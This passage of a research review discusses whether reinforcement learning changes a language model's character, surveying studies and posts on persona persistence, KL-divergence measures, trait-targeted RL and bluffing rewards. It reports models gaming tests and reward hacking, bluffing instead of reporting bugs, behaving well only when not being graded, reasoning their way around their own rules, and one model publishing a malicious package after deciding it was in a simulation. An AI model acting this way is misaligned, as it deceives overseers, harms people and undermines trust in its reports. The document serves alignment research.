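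DeepSeek has released V3-Base, R1-Zero, R1 and the six distilled models, so researchers can measure how far RL alone moved R1-Zero from V3-Base, and how far the whole pipeline moved R1. To isolate R1's final RL stage, they would also need Dev3's parameters, but *DeepSeek-R1* gives only benchmark scores for the Dev models. The Qwen team has released Qwen3's models under an open licence, but its base models already include the 5-trillion-token reasoning stage, so they can't stand in for a raw pretrained model.

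Outsiders depend on the developer to compare a closed model with its base model. For example, the coin-flip experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the finished model with its base model, and only Anthropic had access to both.

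## Does a larger update change a model's character or only its skills?

Even with the right baseline, the distance RL moved a model doesn't show what changed. Yet defenders of the small-update argument often infer from a small distance that a model's dispositions survived, and critics often infer from a large RL budget that they didn't. Experiments that test behaviour directly suggest that RL can change a model's character for better or worse, and that the result depends more on which behaviour is rewarded than on how much RL is used.

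### Skills, habits and character

A skill is something a model can do, such as multiplying 347 by 28. A habit of reasoning is its usual way of going about a task, such as writing "wait" and checking the last step. Character covers values, honesty and goals, and shows in what a model does when it could just as easily do something else, for example whether it admits that it never ran the tests. We can judge a skill from a model's best attempts, but to judge its character we need to know what it usually does in many kinds of situations.

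A model's visible habits can change without much effect on its skills. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by checking whether the predicted answer changes when the reasoning is cut short. On tasks where the reasoning mattered little by this and a related measure, RL without written reasoning improved accuracy about as much as RL with it. So longer and more careful-looking reasoning is weak evidence that a model has become more skilled, and even weaker evidence about its character.

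Character may not be a single quantity either. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many tests of traits such as honesty, sycophancy and cheating. The average rank correlation between two tests was only about 0.11, so a model that did well on one was only slightly more likely to do well on another. Still, one underlying factor explained 28% of the variation in scores, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. A claim that RL changed a model's character therefore needs to specify which traits changed.

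### What mathematics problems can show

Many published measurements of how far RL moves a model were made on mathematics problems. Honest and dishonest characters can be equally good at mathematics, so KL divergence on these problems can reveal changes in skills and reasoning habits, but hardly anything about honesty.

Adding prompts that do test honesty wouldn't help if researchers reported only the total. Suppose a model that hasn't run its tests admits this 95% of the time before RL and 40% of the time afterwards. For a yes/no behaviour like this, the KL divergence is

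0.4 × log(0.4/0.95) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.05) ≈ 1.1 nats

In an earlier example, doubling the probability of 280 tokens in a long solution came to 194 nats. If the same response also included the change that made the model much less honest, the total would be about 195 nats, and nobody could detect the loss of honesty from that number.

So researchers have to test for particular traits, and few studies of RLVR do. According to *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), this research has focused on average task performance and efficiency, and comparatively little of it covers what happens when a system prompt gives the model a different persona.

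### The case that character carries over

The best case for persistence comes from Marks and colleagues, who offer three kinds of evidence. One is their impression, mentioned earlier, that the persona theory didn't become a worse guide to behaviour as post-training grew in 2025. This deserves some weight because they work closely with Claude, but it isn't a measurement, and it might not apply to companies that put less effort into their models' character than Anthropic does.

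The evidence from inside the models is stronger. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into features, each active on only a small share of inputs. An autoencoder trained on a base model usually also works well on the post-trained version, which suggests that the features still represent similar concepts. Marks and colleagues also cite a study of the "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much the model behaves like an assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

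Still, two models can share concepts and have different characters, since a liar needs a concept of lying as much as an honest person does. Marks and colleagues cite another study, in which researchers trained GPT-4o on narrow misbehaviour until it misbehaved broadly. A feature that controlled much of this change was also active on pretraining quotations from morally questionable characters. The concept had survived from pretraining, and the model's character changed because the model used it more. This helps researchers detect bad dispositions, because they know what to look for, but it doesn't show that good dispositions persist. Marks and colleagues add that features learned from scratch may be harder to interpret, in which case researchers would mostly find the reused ones.

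Their remaining evidence is that post-trained models mostly continue text as base models do when it isn't in chat format. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers for a user's message. The model didn't write a poem. It treated the sentence as part of a programming notebook file and wrote the file's settings next. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the network pursues goals of its own behind the Assistant. But this is weak evidence about how much the Assistant itself has changed, because a model could behave like its base model on notebook files and still behave very differently from it in every conversation.

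Marks and colleagues also report exceptions, including the coin-flip experiment described earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the result that led to its preferred task (by 88% to 1% in one case) and its base model typically didn't. In another test outside any conversation, Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when it had to continue a document of instructions for making a biological weapon. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, that the model may have learned to tell stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like, or that the network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences.

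Under any of these explanations, post-training gave the model a preference that its base model didn't show, which is a change in something like character. We can't tell from the experiment how much of that change came from RL, because it compares the base model with the model produced by the whole pipeline.

### When any strategy that works gets the reward

Critics of the persona account point out that RL reinforces whatever earned the reward, whether or not any human-like character would have done it. A little RL may look like choosing a character, because a model that becomes more careful or polite also becomes more like some of the people in its training text. With much more RL, they expect the model to find strategies that none of those people would use.

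The main evidence for such a transition is that chains of thought can become less readable and less faithful under strong RL. R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese is a mild example. But this is a change in reasoning habits, and an honest model could reason in a mixture of languages. Human text also still heavily shapes the chains of thought that people can read. Such a transition is a real possibility, but nobody has shown where it would occur or whether any current model has passed it.

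*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* explains more specifically how reasoning could be separate from character. A model can solve a problem by proposing an answer, writing "wait", proposing another from scratch, repeating this a few times and picking the best. This procedure doesn't depend on a persona, though a persona can still affect which answers the model proposes and how it chooses between them. In the essay's example, a robot has to make coffee and a baby is in the way. A robot with a friendly character either never thinks of kicking the baby aside or rejects the idea because it would hurt the baby.

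RL makes a model better at both proposing options and choosing among them, as measured by the reward. If the reward depends only on the coffee, it does nothing to preserve the model's consideration for the baby. The essay predicts that a huge amount of RLVR would develop Claude's persona differently from how people develop their values, and would therefore produce different values. This is a theoretical argument about superintelligent systems, and no experiment supports it.

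A reader replied that the motivations developers reinforce throughout post-training should mostly persist, because a model never has to suddenly guess how a superintelligence would behave. The reader argued that a model that turned on people once it became powerful would have been misaligned all along. This is a good response to concerns about a sudden break, but it is less reassuring about gradual change, since thousands of small steps can add up to a large one.

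### Different characters in different settings

Jan Betley, whose earlier experiment produced broad malice by training on insecure code, proposes in *RL creates split personas* (2026) that RL makes a model's character depend on its situation. In his account, a model that has had enough RL adopts whichever persona is most likely to earn the reward in the current context, including that persona's beliefs about where it is.

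He suggests that a training environment that rewards cheating pushes the model towards a general lesson, "hacking is OK", and a conditional one, "hacking is OK in scenarios like this". Training in other environments would then cancel the general lesson but leave part of the conditional one.

Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose a model cheats on one task in a thousand, which is a log-odds of −6.9. Ten rounds of flawed coding tasks each add 1 to its general tendency to cheat and another 1 to its tendency to cheat on coding tasks. Ten rounds of alignment training in ordinary conversations each subtract 1 from the general tendency. The log-odds are then

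in conversation: −6.9 + 10 − 10 = −6.9, or 0.1%

on coding tasks: −6.9 + 10 − 10 + 10 = 3.1, or about 96%

Someone who tested the model only in conversation would conclude that RL had left its character alone.

Betley applies the idea to an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the real internet during a cybersecurity test. The model reasoned that this would be a real and unacceptable attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities securing its connections, though these were genuine. Betley points out that if training sometimes rewards attacks on real-looking systems and never penalises them, a model gains nothing by concluding that a system is real. It may learn to believe it is in a simulation whenever that belief permits what the task seems to need.

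Betley presents no new experiments and calls his account "far from being proven". He relies on published work about models that misbehave only in certain contexts, the recent hacking incidents, and some unpublished experiments of his own. He acknowledges a rival explanation, that there is a single persona which tries to please whatever is grading it. This would better explain why models write more about the grader as RL goes on. Also, according to Anthropic, its most recent model stopped attacking once it realised that the environment was real. Betley speculates that this model had less RL.

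A commenter on *RL creates split personas* quotes more direct evidence from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The model then took whatever action it believed would earn a high reward, even if the action was harmful or deceptive. But it appeared aligned when nothing suggested it was being graded, or when the honest action would also earn the reward. It showed none of the broad malice that Anthropic had found in its earlier experiment with cheating on coding tasks. The same kind of training can therefore change a model's character broadly or only under certain conditions.

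A conditional change also makes it harder to define a model's honesty. Marks and colleagues describe an imaginary model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows only about those up to 2020. Developers train the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be sincere, but the user would still get a false picture of what the model knows.

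### Rewarding a model for breaking its own rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a trained character survives RL that works against it. They used synthetic documents, example answers and RL with a judge to teach a short constitution to gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The constitution required the model to be honest, avoid harm and never game an evaluation. It also required the model to prefer certain cheeses and favour America, which the researchers could track easily because the original model had neither preference.

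The researchers then ran RL in coding environments that rewarded cheating. They measured the effect with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the trained character also learned to cheat. Devoting about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution didn't reduce the cheating.

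However, on short writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule, which were unlike the coding environments, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model after the same RL. This fits Betley's account fairly well, because the rewarded behaviour changed in the setting where it was rewarded and much of the character survived elsewhere.

The effects on the two arbitrary preferences were harder to predict. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived later RL. But the preference for America often weakened, even when the later RL didn't reward anything contrary to the constitution, so RL can weaken a trait as a side effect.

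Betley had also suggested, with less confidence, that stronger character training would lead to more motivated reasoning, in which a model produces arguments for the conclusion that earns reward. Khursheed and colleagues found this in another experiment, where RL rewarded breaking the rule against harm. When the character-trained models broke the rule, their reasoning first included an argument that the rule didn't apply in 92% of cases, compared with 34% for the original model. Betley thanks Roger for discussions of his post, so this wasn't a fully independent test of the prediction. Still, the result suggests that a model's reasoning can continue to refer to its values after they have stopped controlling what it does.

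The study used one small model and rewarded cheating in every coding environment, a much worse setup than a developer would intend. It shows what a bad reward can do but doesn't measure how often ordinary RL has the same effect.

### When a bluff pays better than an honest answer

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a reward favours bluffing. Suppose a program has a bug that the tests miss. If the model calls the program correct, it earns b, because no test contradicts it. If it calls the program buggy and gives an input that exposes the bug, it earns r, but only if the input works, which happens with probability p. The honest answer earns more on average when p × r is greater than b, or

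pr/b > 1

With p = 0.7 and r = 1, honesty pays better if a bluff earns 0.5 and worse if it earns 0.9.

The researchers trained small models on logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, setting the payoffs so that the ratio was above 1 in some runs and below 1 in others. Honesty had not collapsed at the end of any run with a ratio above 1. Runs a little below 1 could recover if practice raised the success rate p fast enough. To test this explanation, the researchers compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, at the model's initial success rate. On one logic task with a ratio of 0.95, four runs with the checker ended 68% to 85% honest after 160 steps, while honesty collapsed in all four runs with the lottery.

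The runs used the same starting model, number of steps and initial average reward, so the amount of RL can't explain why some models ended up honest and others ended up bluffing. Increasing the reward for the honest verdict didn't always help. At a reward ratio of 3, two code models labeled about half of correct programs as buggy.

On one of the logic tasks, the researchers also checked whether a model still knew the true answers after its honesty had collapsed. Before RL, they had fitted a simple classifier to read the true answer from the model's internal activity, and it still worked after RL. The model had kept its knowledge, as a defender would expect, but no longer reported it honestly. This result covers honesty about only one kind of verdict, so we can't tell whether these models would also have become less honest in conversation.

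### RL for better character

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tried to improve a model's character with RL. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations that test these traits in 12 areas, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. They trained one model on a mixture of 5% this data and 95% standard RL data. They trained a comparison model from the same starting point with the same amount of RL, using only the standard data.

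The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside the training data, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The model also matched or beat the comparison model on every capability test, so its behaviour improved without a loss of skill.

In the most informative version, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Medical knowledge can't explain these gains, so RL had apparently changed something more general than a skill.

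In another control, the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. None of ten representative tests improved significantly, whereas seven did when they rewarded the traits. This suggests that rewarding the traits caused the change.

Two other explanations account for at most part of the result. The trait-trained model refused more often than the other model, in 24% of responses on the alignment tests compared with 13%, and in 2.7% of everyday conversations compared with 1.5%. But when neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests. It might also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. It did better on 14 of 16 tests built from real user traffic, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. I think that smaller gain is the better guide to what users would notice.

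The researchers also tried to undo the improvement. Prompting the models to give bad medical guidance lowered their average scores across five health and mental-health tests, from 0.395 to 0.144 for the comparison model and from 0.455 to 0.336 for the trait-trained model. Prompting them to give careful guidance helped both about equally. The researchers then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. Scores on three broader alignment tests fell by an average of 0.10 for the trait-trained model and 0.36 for a model that had received no RL, so ordinary RL might have given the same protection. In their summary for OpenAI's blog, Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that training can entrench personas more or less deeply, and that RL may be a way to entrench good ones.

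These results count against the small-update argument. If changing 5% of the RL data can make a model more honest in areas the data never covered, then RL can change a model's character, and developers can't assume the dispositions from pretraining will survive it. The results fit the persona theory well, since training on health conversations should affect coding if both depend on the same Assistant. They also give a different reason for optimism, because developers can use RL to improve a model's character instead of hoping RL leaves it alone.

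This optimism depends on what else the model is trained on. OpenAI's trait data reduced cheating on code when the other 95% of the data was a standard mixture, but Khursheed and colleagues' questions about the constitution had no such effect when every coding environment rewarded cheating. The two experiments used different models, data and tests, so we can't say how many flawed environments would cancel the benefit. Betley thinks it's possible that no amount of alignment training would be enough while a developer also trains on environments that reward misbehaviour. If RL entrenches whatever character it rewards, a bad character could be as hard to remove as a good one.
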